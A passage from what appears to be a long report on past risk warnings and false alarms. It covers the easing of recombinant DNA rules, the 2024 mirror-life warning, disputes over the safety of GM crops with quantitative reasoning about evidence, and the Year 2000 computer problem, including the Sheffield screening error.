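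In September 1977, before the polyoma results were in, Berg sent Daniel Nathans, another signatory of the 1974 letter, four drafts of a sequel (Berg 1977). By February 1978 he had written that more than 250 investigations had produced "no indication of harm to humans or the environment", that the earlier apprehensions were "exaggerated and unwarranted", and that legislation was unnecessary. He never published the sequel. Kennedy had withdrawn his support for the Senate bill, and no bill reached the floor of either house.

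The record of 250 investigations without a visible accident offered only limited reassurance. If each investigation had carried a 1.2% chance of a visible accident, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in all 250. So the record alone could rule out only risks larger than about 1% per investigation, and it was less informative about cancers, which might take many years to appear. The evidence about K-12 and how it behaves was much stronger.

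The NIH lowered most containment levels in December 1978 and exempted some experiments. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. In 1983 the guidelines were still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, but they covered far fewer experiments.

### Did evidence dissolve the fear?

Berg and Singer write that scientists knew little about the risks in 1974, began with strict rules and relaxed them as they learned more. Twenty years later, researchers had done "literally millions of experiments" without a documented hazard to public health. Berg and Singer also count it as a success that restrictive national legislation never passed.

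The historian Susan Wright gives a different account. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), she argues that scientists united to stop legislation and narrowed a broad question about hazards to whether one weakened strain was safe. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she concludes that the dispute ended through "the exertion of social interests", including those of companies and governments, and not because anyone had resolved the technical problems.

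The order of events partly supports Wright. The NIH's advisory committee began drafting revised rules in the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth meeting. The NIH relaxed the rules before the polyoma team published its results, and four months before it proposed a formal programme to assess the risks in April 1979. Wright is also right that the question narrowed. In 1974 Berg's committee had worried that *E. coli* might pass new DNA to other gut organisms. The Falmouth consensus was that K-12 itself could not become a pathogen, and some participants later complained that reports of the meeting had confused these two separate risks.

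Britain offers a rough comparison. Its advisory committee gave seats to trade unions representing laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 its policy differed from the American one, although both countries had the same evidence. People who would be the first to fall ill may reasonably demand a lower risk than people whose careers depend on the research, so the difference does not show that either side misread the science.

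But politics cannot fully explain the reassurance. Curtiss had asked for stricter rules than Berg in 1974, and according to the National Library of Medicine he too came to regard work with K-12 as harmless. Anderson had presented evidence of the strain's weakness before there was any bill in Congress to defeat. The NIH also considered more than K-12 before it revised the rules, holding separate meetings on animal viruses and plant pathogens.

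The best explanation seems to be that the evidence justified relaxing the rules for K-12, and the threat of legislation led scientists to say so hastily and in such broad terms. Berg's draft combined a scientific reassessment with an argument against a law. Readers in 1978 had reason to discount it somewhat, as readers in 2026 had reason to discount warnings from people whose company was about to sell shares.

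### Watson's moral

Watson later concluded from the affair that scientists should never postpone experiments with clearly defined benefits "for fear of dangers that can't be quantified". To his knowledge, recombinant DNA had not made anyone ill.

The rule requires scientists to quantify the risks but not the benefits, which nobody in 1974 could quantify either. Berg and Singer admit that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted. More seriously, people can seldom quantify the danger of something new, so the rule would allow almost every first experiment, however bad the worst outcome might be.

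People can reason about a risk without knowing its size. Suppose, for illustration, that a seven-month pause causes 1,000 deaths by delaying medicines, and that the epidemic Pollack feared would kill ten million people. The pause would then save lives on average if it removed a risk greater than 1 in 10,000. Biologists only needed to ask whether they could be confident that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, and in 1974 they had no good grounds for that confidence.

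The same calculation also partly supports Watson's complaint. If the pause turns into years of restrictions that lead to 30,000 deaths, the threshold rises to 3 in 1,000, and by 1978 a risk that large was hard to believe. Fredrickson points out another problem with delay, which is that scientists had forbidden the experiments that could have shown whether the danger was real. A pause removes risk only if people use it to learn something or to find a safer method. Brenner's weakened bacteria were such a method, because they let researchers learn while limiting the consequences of a mistake.

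Some of the precautions were worth having even though the feared epidemic never came. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, notes that biochemists were moving into work with microbes without established safety habits. Many still pipetted cultures by mouth. Better laboratory practice protected them from ordinary infections.

Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, thinks that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of harm or the many benefits that followed. He is right about judging the decision, since Berg's committee could use only what it knew in 1974. But the later record is good evidence about how large the risk was. A million experiments without an accident would put the average risk below about 3 in a million per experiment, at the usual 95% confidence. The preparedness paradox, in which precautions seem unnecessary because they worked, doesn't explain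 this record, at least for ordinary work, because researchers have done most of these experiments since the rules were relaxed.

However, a few experiments can be very dangerous even if the average one is safe. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile reported that adding one mouse gene to the mousepox virus had produced a strain that killed mice normally resistant to the disease. We can learn little about an experiment like that from decades of safe work with K-12. That safety record shows that the public's fear of recombinant DNA in general was mistaken and that Watson guessed correctly, but not that he had better reasons than Singer in February 1975.

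### Mirror life

In December 2024 biologists published another warning, in *Science*, about an organism that nobody had made. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each molecule. *Mirror life* would use the opposite forms. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that 38 scientists issued the warning.

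The danger they described comes from the shapes of a mirror bacterium's molecules. Immune systems recognize and break down microbes with proteins that fit ordinary molecules, and those proteins might not bind to mirror ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect a mirror bacterium either. If it could feed itself, it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

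Like Berg's committee, the 38 gave no probability. They said they could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections across many species. Some of them had wanted to build mirror cells themselves, but the group said nobody should create a mirror bacterium unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. They also said such a bacterium was at least ten years away. Alongside the article they released a technical report of about 300 pages, so that skeptics could challenge whichever step in the argument seemed weakest.

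They were asking for more than Berg had, because their proposed halt had no end date and left the burden of proof with anyone who wanted to go ahead. But it also meant giving up less, which matters a great deal when the probability of disaster is unknown. Boyer and Cohen's technique was already in use and had immense promise, while nobody yet depended on mirror bacteria for anything. Chemists can make mirror-image molecules for use as drugs without a living mirror cell, and the 38 wanted that research to continue.

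Some critics thought the warning premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. Others doubted that a mirror bacterium could survive in the wild, where most food has the wrong handedness. The 38 had already answered that some ordinary bacteria can live on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, worried that fear of a distant organism would hold back useful work on molecules. This is the strongest objection, because the harm would be felt now, and because a narrow request did grow into broad restrictions in the 1970s.

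Scientists discussed mirror life at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. By then few were defending the creation of a mirror organism. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" it would be a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Ireland adds that preventing it was proving difficult and that scientists still had to decide where to draw the line. In June 2026, *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) described scientists pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), which RAND published in November for officials who might never have heard of the subject, estimates that mirror life could be ten to thirty years away.

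Researchers can test parts of the argument safely, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror-image proteins. They cannot run an equivalent of the polyoma experiment, because a complete test would require creating the organism they want to prevent. Nobody may ever find out whether the warning was a false alarm if everyone heeds it.

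## Genetically modified crops: scientists against public fear

A *genetically modified* (GM) crop is one whose DNA scientists have changed directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Biologists began making them in the 1980s, using the gene-splicing they had argued about at Asilomar, and farmers started planting them on a large scale in the mid-1990s. Many people feared that the food would harm them. Scientists have spent decades telling them that it is safe to eat, with more evidence than most attempts to calm the public about a new technology have had.

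Nearly all the GM crops that farmers grow tolerate a weedkiller, resist insects, or do both. The weedkiller is usually glyphosate, which Monsanto sold as Roundup, and a farmer can spray it over a whole field without killing the crop. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that destroys the gut of certain insects. By 2015 crops with one or both traits covered about 12% of the world's planted cropland.

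### What the National Academies found

The fullest assessment is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). Its 20-member committee heard 80 speakers, read more than 700 public comments and drew on more than 900 publications. Earlier reviewers had judged GM food safe, but the committee went back to the original studies.

The committee had three main kinds of evidence about health. Researchers had fed GM food to animals, mostly rodents, and compared them with animals on ordinary food. Long-term records showed how livestock had fared before and after their feed became mostly GM. The committee also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people have eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where people eat little of it. The trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, autism and food allergies showed no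 pattern that suggested GM food was a cause. The committee found no evidence that the GM foods on sale posed a greater risk to health than their conventional counterparts.

Each of the three kinds of evidence has a weakness. The rodent tests used so few animals that they could miss real differences. Farmers slaughter most livestock before slow diseases would appear. A comparison of continents would not reveal a 1% rise in one cancer. But a large harm is unlikely to have gone undetected in all three.

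The committee stated its conclusion "very carefully", because any new food may have subtle effects that go undetected or take time to develop. It also refused to make sweeping statements about GM crops, since nearly all its data concerned two traits in maize, soybean and cotton. It found no conclusive evidence that the crops had caused environmental problems, though weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate and become a serious problem for farmers. It also corrected some of the promises about yields, finding that GM traits had protected them in some places but that US yields had not risen noticeably faster since farmers adopted the traits. The report is a good example of the debunking norm, because the committee tested hopeful claims as strictly as frightening ones.

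The public was much less confident than scientists that genetically modified (GM) food was safe. According to WSHU (2015), a Pew Research Center survey found that 37% of American adults thought GM food safe to eat, against 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Those scientists came from every field, so most had never studied crops. Discover's *New Report Highlights Divide between Scientists and Public* noted that this was the widest gap on any issue in the survey but warned readers not to take the results at face value. The answers are hard to interpret partly because someone who sees a 2% chance of harm could honestly answer either "safe" or "unsafe".

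Pew's follow-up survey of 1,480 people suggests a partial explanation. Collins reported in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* that most of them thought scientists were still divided, and people cannot defer to a consensus they do not know exists. In its earlier survey, Pew found that political ideology did not predict views on GM food, but that people who thought science had improved food in general were more likely to call GM food safe.

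### Monarch butterflies

Pollen from Bt corn drifts onto milkweed, the only plant that monarch caterpillars eat. For *Transgenic pollen harms monarch larvae*, Losey, Rayor and Carter (1999) dusted milkweed leaves with Bt pollen or ordinary corn pollen in a Cornell University laboratory and left other leaves bare. They put five young caterpillars on each of five leaves per treatment. Milius reported in *Science News* that about half the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen died within four days, while all those on leaves with ordinary pollen survived.

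John Losey had hesitated to publish. According to Prospect's *The butterfly flap*, a colleague had criticized the work, and Losey needed senior colleagues' support to get tenure. He decided it "would have been irresponsible" to keep the results from scientists and the public. He also said only field tests could confirm them. American Scientist's *Ecology of Transgenic Crops* (2001) reports that opponents of GM crops cited the paper as evidence of potentially devastating harm, while supporters largely dismissed it.

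The critics had good points, but their objections did not rule out the danger. The Parrott Lab, a crop genetics laboratory at the University of Georgia, objects in *GMO corn kills monarch butterflies* that Losey's team never measured the dose or compared it with real fields, and that ground-up anthers, the parts of the flower that hold the pollen, had contaminated the sample. It adds that few caterpillars are feeding when corn sheds its pollen. Hansen Jesse and Obrycki (2000), in *Field deposition of Bt transgenic corn pollen*, used milkweed that had collected its pollen naturally in a cornfield. In 48 hours, 20% of the caterpillars on leaves with Bt pollen died, compared with 3% on leaves without pollen and none on leaves with ordinary pollen.

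In 2001, field studies largely settled whether pollen from Bt corn threatened monarch butterflies. Mark Sears of the University of Guelph and colleagues in the United States and Canada measured how toxic the pollen was, how much of it landed on milkweed and how many caterpillars were exposed to it. Pollen from most commercial types of Bt corn contained little toxin and had no acute effect at the densities they found in fields. One early type was much more toxic, but farmers planted little of it and its makers were phasing it out. The team judged the effect on monarch populations negligible.

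Even if Losey's death rate is correct, the total loss depends on how many caterpillars are exposed. Bt corn then covered about 19% of North American corn land. If half of all monarch caterpillars lived in or near cornfields, a third of those were feeding while pollen fell, and half of the caterpillars exposed to Bt pollen died, the loss would be 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.5, or about 1.6% of the population. It would be far smaller with the less toxic pollen of the Bt corn that most farmers grew.

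So the warning about pollen was largely a false alarm, but a reasonable one, since nobody had measured the exposure in 1999. Monarch numbers later fell, and some researchers suspected glyphosate, because it kills the milkweed in fields of tolerant crops. The National Academies committee found that, as of March 2016, studies had not shown that this caused the decline, but researchers had not agreed to rule it out. The field studies had cleared Bt pollen, but they did not show that GM crops were harmless to monarchs, because Sears and colleagues had not tested for other kinds of harm.

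### Séralini's rats

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini of the University of Caen reported that GM maize and the herbicide Roundup gave rats tumours and shortened their lives. His team had followed 200 rats for two years. Some ate NK603, a Roundup-tolerant maize, some ate the same maize from fields sprayed with Roundup, and some drank water containing Roundup. The team tested each treatment at three doses, which made nine groups, and compared them with a single control group. Each group had ten males and ten females. The paper included photographs of rats with enormous tumours. Journalists could see it early only if they agreed not to consult other scientists before publication, so the first stories appeared without outside criticism.

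The rats belonged to a strain that often develops tumours with no treatment at all. With ten animals in a group, luck can produce alarming results. If half of untreated rats get a tumour, the chance that eight or more in a group of ten would get one is about 5.5%. But the study had 18 treated groups, counting males and females separately, so the chance that at least one group would have eight or more rats with tumours by luck alone is about 64%.

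Other evidence also counted against Séralini's conclusion. Monsanto, which made the maize and had an obvious interest in the answer, objected in an internal critique (2019) that rats on higher doses did not do consistently worse, and that deaths and tumours in every group were within the strain's normal range. But ISAAA, which promotes biotechnology, reports in *Scientific Assessments Dismiss Séralini's Claims about Health Effects of GM Crops* that public bodies in Germany and France also found the design fundamentally flawed. Séralini's team suggested that Roundup disrupts hormones, which might explain why harm did not rise with dose. That is possible, but the hypothesis fits almost any pattern of results, so these results give it little support. AOCS's *Swift response to paper on feeding GMO corn, glyphosate* added that about a dozen other long-term studies of GM crops had found nothing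 similar.

In November 2013 the editor of *Food and Chemical Toxicology*, Wallace Hayes, asked Séralini to withdraw the paper. Séralini refused, and the journal retracted it. Hayes had found no fraud but judged the results inconclusive. Another journal republished the study in 2014.

Séralini's supporters had one fair complaint, that journals seldom retract a paper merely because its results are inconclusive. The Nature Institute, which is critical of genetic engineering, also pointed out that other feeding studies share some of his study's shortcomings. As with the rats dosed with dioxin, a study this small offers little reassurance when it finds no harm, and scientists who demand large samples only from alarming studies will miss some real harms. The National Academies committee recommended that governments pay for independent follow-up whenever a reasonably designed early study gives an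 unclear result, which would inform the public better than a retraction.

### The caddisfly paper

On 9 October 2007, Emma Rosi-Marshall, a stream ecologist at Loyola University Chicago, and colleagues published a study of 12 streams in Indiana. They found that leaves, stalks, cobs and pollen from Bt maize were washing into the water. In the laboratory, caddisfly larvae that ate only Bt maize debris grew half as fast as larvae that ate debris from conventional maize. Caddisflies are food for fish and other animals. The Nature Institute quotes the researchers' measured recommendation that safety tests of GM crops include stream insects. But the researchers also wrote in their abstract that widespread planting of Bt crops "has unexpected ecosystem-scale consequences", which a laboratory feeding test could not show.

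Scientists had legitimate objections to the method. Biofortified's *Even scientists make mistakes* (2008) summarizes two published rebuttals, one by Roger Beachy and colleagues and one by Wayne Parrott, who runs the Georgia laboratory that criticized Losey. Parrott wanted the team to test several doses to see whether more toxin did more harm. Others asked why the team had not compared Bt maize with plants identical except for the Bt gene. ifrik's *Adverse effects of Bt toxins on water insects*, on a personal website, gives a reasonable answer. Bt maize can contain more lignin, a tough substance that slows decay, so the team chose conventional varieties with matching lignin levels. More experiments could resolve a dispute like this.

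Beachy and colleagues also complained that the media use such papers to fuel controversy whether or not the science is strong. This may be true, and it is a reason to worry about the headlines, but it has no bearing on whether the results on larval growth are correct.

Waltz (2009), in *GM crops*, a report for *Nature*, wrote that papers suggesting GM crops might harm the environment attract "a hail of abuse from other scientists". She reported that some of the team's critics complained to the National Science Foundation, which had funded the work, and some accused the team of misconduct. According to an abstract of her article, they were determined to stop papers they considered flawed from influencing policy. They were acting on the debunking norm and probably believed they were protecting the public. But a complaint to a funder mainly gives researchers a reason to study something else,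 while a letter to a journal about missing doses gives them something to answer or test.

Pressure of this kind can make later reassurance less reliable. Suppose a crop harms an insect, and five teams study it, each with a 40% chance of detecting the harm. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If half the researchers who find harm decide not to publish, each team's chance of reporting it falls to 20%, and the chance of no report rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The absence of published reports of harm would then be much weaker evidence of safety.

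Nobody knows how many researchers have stayed silent about GM crops. Losey nearly did, but he and Rosi-Marshall both published in leading journals. Such silence would also damage ecological research more than the case for food safety, because disease trends and livestock records do not depend on whether a biologist dares to publish.

### Repeated small chances of ruin

The trader and essayist Nassim Taleb, known for *The Black Swan*, thought most of this evidence was irrelevant. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) focus on "ruin", a loss nobody can recover from, such as human extinction or the end of life on the planet. They argue that a society that keeps accepting small chances of ruin will eventually be ruined.

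If each exposure carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving one is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of ruin is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Taleb and colleagues use one in ten thousand as an example of a risk that looks small. With that value for p, the formula gives:

| Exposures (n) | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
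| 50,000 | 99.3% |

They add that weighing costs against benefits makes no sense here, because ruin is permanent and its cost is therefore infinite. An infinite loss reduces the threshold C/L to zero, so anyone proposing an action with a suspected risk of ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe, and critics need not show that it is harmful. A record without disasters is not enough to show this, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

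Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination and small amounts of nuclear power from the principle, because an accident with either would stay local. They think GM crops differ because their genes can spread to wild plants, because billions of people eat them, and because farmers plant the same few varieties over huge areas. In conventional breeding, they say, changes are small and a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads, but genetic engineers skip this slow testing.

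The usual rebuttal, that people have eaten GM food for twenty years without harm, does not refute this argument. At 95% confidence, twenty years without ruin would rule out only an annual risk of ruin above about 14%. The statistician Andrew Gelman did not agree with everything Taleb writes but was "generally sympathetic to his perspective" (Gelman, 2015).

The chance of ruin approaches certainty if p stays above some fixed level, but it may not if p keeps falling. If scientists learned enough from each crop to make the next one half as risky, the total risk would never exceed twice the first crop's risk, or 2 in 10,000 in the example. Even a constant p can leave the total small, since 10,000 crops at one in a trillion each would carry a total risk of about one in a hundred million. Steven Novella, a neurologist writing for The NESS (2014), accepted that people should have essentially no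 tolerance for a risk of extinction, but said he would take a one-in-a-trillion chance. Treating ruin as infinitely bad makes even that chance unacceptable. It also makes it impossible to compare two options that each carry some chance of ruin, and refusing a technology might carry one too.

Biologists replied that conventional breeding would fail the same test. Debunking Denialism (2014) argued that anyone who accepts conventional crops despite their risks must also accept GM crops. Conventional breeders also sell a few varieties worldwide, and some create new ones by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which changes many genes at random. Trevor Charles, a biologist who reviewed the paper, asked whether such plants counted as genetically modified.

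In their *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), Taleb and colleagues cited a 2004 National Academy of Sciences list that ranks breeding methods by how likely they are to have unintended effects. Three of the four riskiest methods are forms of genetic engineering, which supports their case, but the riskiest of all is mutation breeding with radiation or chemicals. One engineering method, which uses a bacterium to transfer a gene from a closely related species, ranks below ordinary cross-pollination between related species. Taleb and colleagues conceded that enough mutation breeding would justify concern, and said that they might not agree with the exact order. But if they accept the list even roughly, they cannot separate risky methods from safe ones by whether the crop is GM or conventional.

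Charles also asked what mechanism could turn a local harm into a global one. Taleb and colleagues pointed to failures that spread through banks, power grids and populations with infectious disease. These examples show that connected systems can collapse, but not how a gene for resisting glyphosate would cause a collapse. Taleb's group replied that they were doing probability theory and did not need biology, just as nobody asks an expert on roulette to be a carpenter. But the roulette expert's calculations depend on which slots the wheel has. Probability theory can likewise show how quickly small chances of ruin add up, but it takes biology to find out whether a modified crop carries such a chance.

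David Ropeik, a writer on risk perception, made a similar complaint in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*. He noted that none of the studies Taleb and his colleagues cited pointed to anything like ruin. Two of them came from Séralini's group.

Taleb and colleagues could answer that an unforeseen disaster, by definition, has no known mechanism. That is equally true of every new technology that spreads worldwide, so it gives no reason to single out GM crops. The biologists who warned about mirror life made a stronger case because they described a mechanism that critics could challenge step by step. Taleb and colleagues showed that a technology with a lasting chance of causing ruin would be unacceptable, but not that GM crops carry such a risk.

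### What people in AI took from it

In September 2018 the physicist Jim Al-Khalili, about to become president of the British Science Association, warned of a public backlash against AI. City A.M.'s *Top scientist warns that artificial intelligence could suffer a 'backlash'* quotes him comparing it to "the one we had with GM" in the early 2000s. He wanted researchers and companies to be more open about AI, and expected politicians to neglect the subject if the public lost interest. *Why a Top Scientist Thinks AI Could Face a Massive Public Backlash* (Laursen, 2018) reports that he also thought a backlash could worsen inequality.

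Al-Khalili warned about both AI and fear of it, so a headline that mentioned only the backlash would have left out half of his message. Computing's *UK must avoid 'fear-driven backlash' in artificial intelligence* reports that he considered AI a greater threat than climate change, poverty or terrorism and thought that change was "happening too fast". In *We're a global leader in AI but we must listen to society's concerns* (2019), written for the UK Government, he repeated the comparison with GM crops and asked for wider public debate on the ethics of AI.

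One of his predecessors, the former science minister David Sainsbury, had blamed the timing of the debate. He said in 2010 that the British public often supported controversial research, such as work on stem cells, if scientists explained the risks and benefits early. He thought GM crop technology "had already been foisted on the public" and that the debate came only after people had rejected it, according to Physics Today's *Science needs a better dialog with the public* (2010).

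Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, compares GM crops with AI at length in his essay *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance*. It opens by describing GM crops in terms that could also describe AI, as a long-awaited product of American research and investment that promises to extend lives and reduce poverty. The crops met fierce opposition even though most scientists and policymakers considered them safe. This should worry AI developers who expect expert approval to win over the public.

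Plant scientists tend to draw a different lesson, that rules can outlast the fears that prompted them. In *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth complain that an international agreement singles out organisms made with modern biotechnology for special scrutiny, regardless of the product's risk. An AI developer could make the same complaint about a law that covers every large model. The complaint is stronger for crops, because researchers have compared particular GM crops with conventional ones for decades.

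Sainsbury's advice to talk to the public early applies to AI whether or not AI is dangerous. The comparison with GM crops is less useful for judging how dangerous AI is. An expert who reassures people about GM food can report what most scientists think, but one who gave the same reassurance about AI would have to leave out the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which was a 5% chance of extinction or a similar disaster.

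## The Year 2000 computer problem: was the warning exaggerated?

Plant scientists were trying to calm people who feared GM food, whereas computer engineers in the 1990s had to persuade mostly unworried managers and politicians that a great many computers would go wrong on 1 January 2000. They succeeded, and organizations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. The date passed with only minor trouble, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there had been little to prevent.

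### The fault

The Year 2000 problem, also known as Y2K or the millennium bug, began when programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits to save memory. Memory cost roughly a million times more in 1960 than at the end of the century, according to The New York Review of Books. Few programmers expected their programs to last until 2000.

A program usually works out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1965, the answer in 1999 was 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000 it became 00 − 65 = −65 instead of 35. A program that could not handle a negative age might stop, while one that ignored the minus sign would treat a 35-year-old as a 65-year-old.

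The second kind of failure could spread. Suppose an employer's payroll program wrongly tells a pension fund that a worker is 65, and the fund starts paying a pension and reports it to the tax office. The fund and the tax office now hold false records, even if their own programs handle dates correctly. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national governments' work, listed this corruption of other systems' data among the main risks. A program that stopped could also cause trouble elsewhere, for instance by leaving a factory without parts. Engineers worried most about *embedded systems*, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations, because they are hard to find and often impossible to reprogram.

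The problem caused some errors before 2000. In 1992 a school in Winona, Minnesota, invited 104-year-old Mary Bandar to join a class of four-year-olds, because a computer had calculated her age from the last two digits of each year (92 − 88 = 4). The story comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) by Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem.

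### From "Doomsday 2000" to the United Nations

Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, published an article about the problem in March 1993, but hardly anyone noticed. In September the trade magazine *Computerworld* ran another under the headline "Doomsday 2000", which drew attention. De Jager told IT World Canada that he had not chosen the headline and had never been a doomsayer, but that people kept calling him one.

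Senior managers took longer to persuade than technicians. Thomas cites a British survey of 535 organizations in May 1995, in which 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem but only 15% of senior managers were. Auditors changed this by warning that they might not approve a company's accounts without evidence that its essential systems would work.

Governments followed, and in the US Senate Robert Bennett took up the issue in 1996. The Senate voted unanimously in April 1998 to create a Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem with Bennett as chairman, as the committee recounts in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. President Clinton had set up a council under John Koskinen that February, and Britain had created two agencies. About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998. Koskinen thought that perhaps half of the delegates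 did not know why they were there, according to the Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). More than 170 countries attended a second meeting in June 1999, and by then nearly all of them had a serious national programme.

### What people predicted

The engineers mainly warned that many programs would miscalculate dates unless somebody repaired them. Anyone could test this by setting a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler did so at a Michigan car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed. A British consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2% could give wrong results, according to Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb*. But that figure included programs that made only occasional mistakes, so it showed that the fault was common but not that it was dangerous.

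Predictions of social collapse also depended on the claim that failures would set off others faster than people could repair them. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, was the best-known believer, though LA Weekly pointed out that he was not the only one. Other forecasts were less extreme. A professor of general practice warned of up to 1,500 deaths in Britain's health service, according to HSJ's *Year 2000 and Healthcare Computing*. Bennett said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession.

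In MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* (1999), a columnist recalled telling American television viewers to expect "a few pretty bad situations" but no catastrophe, and adding that nobody really knew. This was a fair way to describe a tail risk. The columnist observed that most people would prefer a mesmerizing revelation to such a bland conclusion.

Many of the most frightening statements were conditional. Koskinen said the world as people knew it would have ended if they had done no more work on the problem after early 1998. *You've got to be Kidding!* (de Jager, 1997) asked readers to imagine a world without air traffic or traffic lights, but began with the words "Unless they are fixed". The quiet New Year disproved North's prediction of collapse but not Koskinen's claim, because people had done a great deal more work by then.

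Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat "to some extent". He blames companies with something to sell, headline writers and religious sects, but he also says some of the exaggeration was necessary to get attention and speed up repairs. De Jager's two articles offer a little support for this view. But auditors got the attention of company boards with an undramatic threat about accounts, so engineers may not have needed to mention doomsday.

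By late 1999 officials were more worried about panic. The Australian Treasury advised privately that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that "bland assurances" did not work, and that people became more confident when they were told which systems were ready and what would happen if others failed. The Center was judging its own network's success, but its finding is plausible because readers can check a list of repaired systems more easily than a promise.

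### What it cost and what went wrong

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Senate committee put American spending at about $100 billion, following the Commerce Department, but also cited estimates from the research firms IDC ($134 billion) and Gartner ($150–225 billion). IDC put the worldwide total at $320 billion. Thomas gives $300–500 billion but calls the range "not well evidenced". All these figures probably overstate the extra cost, because some companies replaced old equipment they would have replaced a few years later anyway.

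Some failures came before the New Year. In the last days of 1999, card machines that checked dates four working days ahead began rejecting customers' cards across Britain when those dates reached 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

Hundreds more problems followed after midnight, most of them trivial. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film rental as lasting a hundred years. Systems that warn pilots of dangerous winds failed at several American airports, but technicians had them all working again in just over two hours. A computer fault at a bank delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. The Senate committee recorded minor faults at seven nuclear plants, none in safety systems.

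A few of the worst failures came from the repairs. A botched fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. An Australian utility that had hurriedly replaced its systems could no longer send accurate bills, ran out of money and needed a state rescue.

### The Sheffield screening error

In the most serious documented failure, a program began miscalculating pregnant women's ages in January 2000. A laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield used the program to estimate each woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome from her age and blood tests. The risk rises with age, so the wrong ages led to wrong estimates. Doctors used the estimates to decide which women to offer amniocentesis, a further test that can cause a miscarriage. Herbert (2000) reported in *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* that one woman was told her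 risk was 1 in 570, and weeks later that it was really 1 in 150.

About 4,000 women from nine hospitals took the test before the laboratory found the fault in late May. Chozos's thesis, *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, which draws on the official inquiry, reports that the program had wrongly put 158 of them in the low-risk group. Chozos reports that two of these women had babies with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* also counted two abortions but reported four births.

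A senior nurse at another hospital had noticed by mid-January that too few women were getting high-risk results, and she telephoned the laboratory at least three times that month. She pointed out that one older woman had been classed as low-risk although her age alone should have made her high-risk. A laboratory employee asked the colleague who had tested the program for Y2K faults, was told that nothing was wrong, and did not record the complaint. A midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern that spring. When someone eventually examined the program, they found and corrected the fault in 37 minutes.

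The case is a problem for both sides of the later argument. Repairing a program only after it fails is cheap if people notice the failure, but this program produced believable numbers for almost five months. Yet the laboratory had taken the recommended precaution, and staff dismissed a correct warning because they trusted their test.

### The case that the world overreacted

The Australian economist John Quiggin is the best-known critic of the spending. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most of it was wasted and that organizations should have adopted a policy of "fix on failure" for all but their critical systems. He had said much the same in newspapers in 1999, before the outcome was known.

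His main evidence is that the countries, firms and schools that did little to prepare had no serious trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the New Year. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, as did many small firms and schools in richer countries.

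Quiggin also thinks the evidence was clear by mid-1999. Many organizations start their financial year early, so their accounting programs had already reached the year 2000. Gartner had forecast that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That estimate was uncertain, because seeing no failures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number as high as three, which would mean five or six critical failures in 2000. Gartner also expected a separate spike at the New Year in failures of embedded systems, such as processors in pumps, which do not depend on the financial year.

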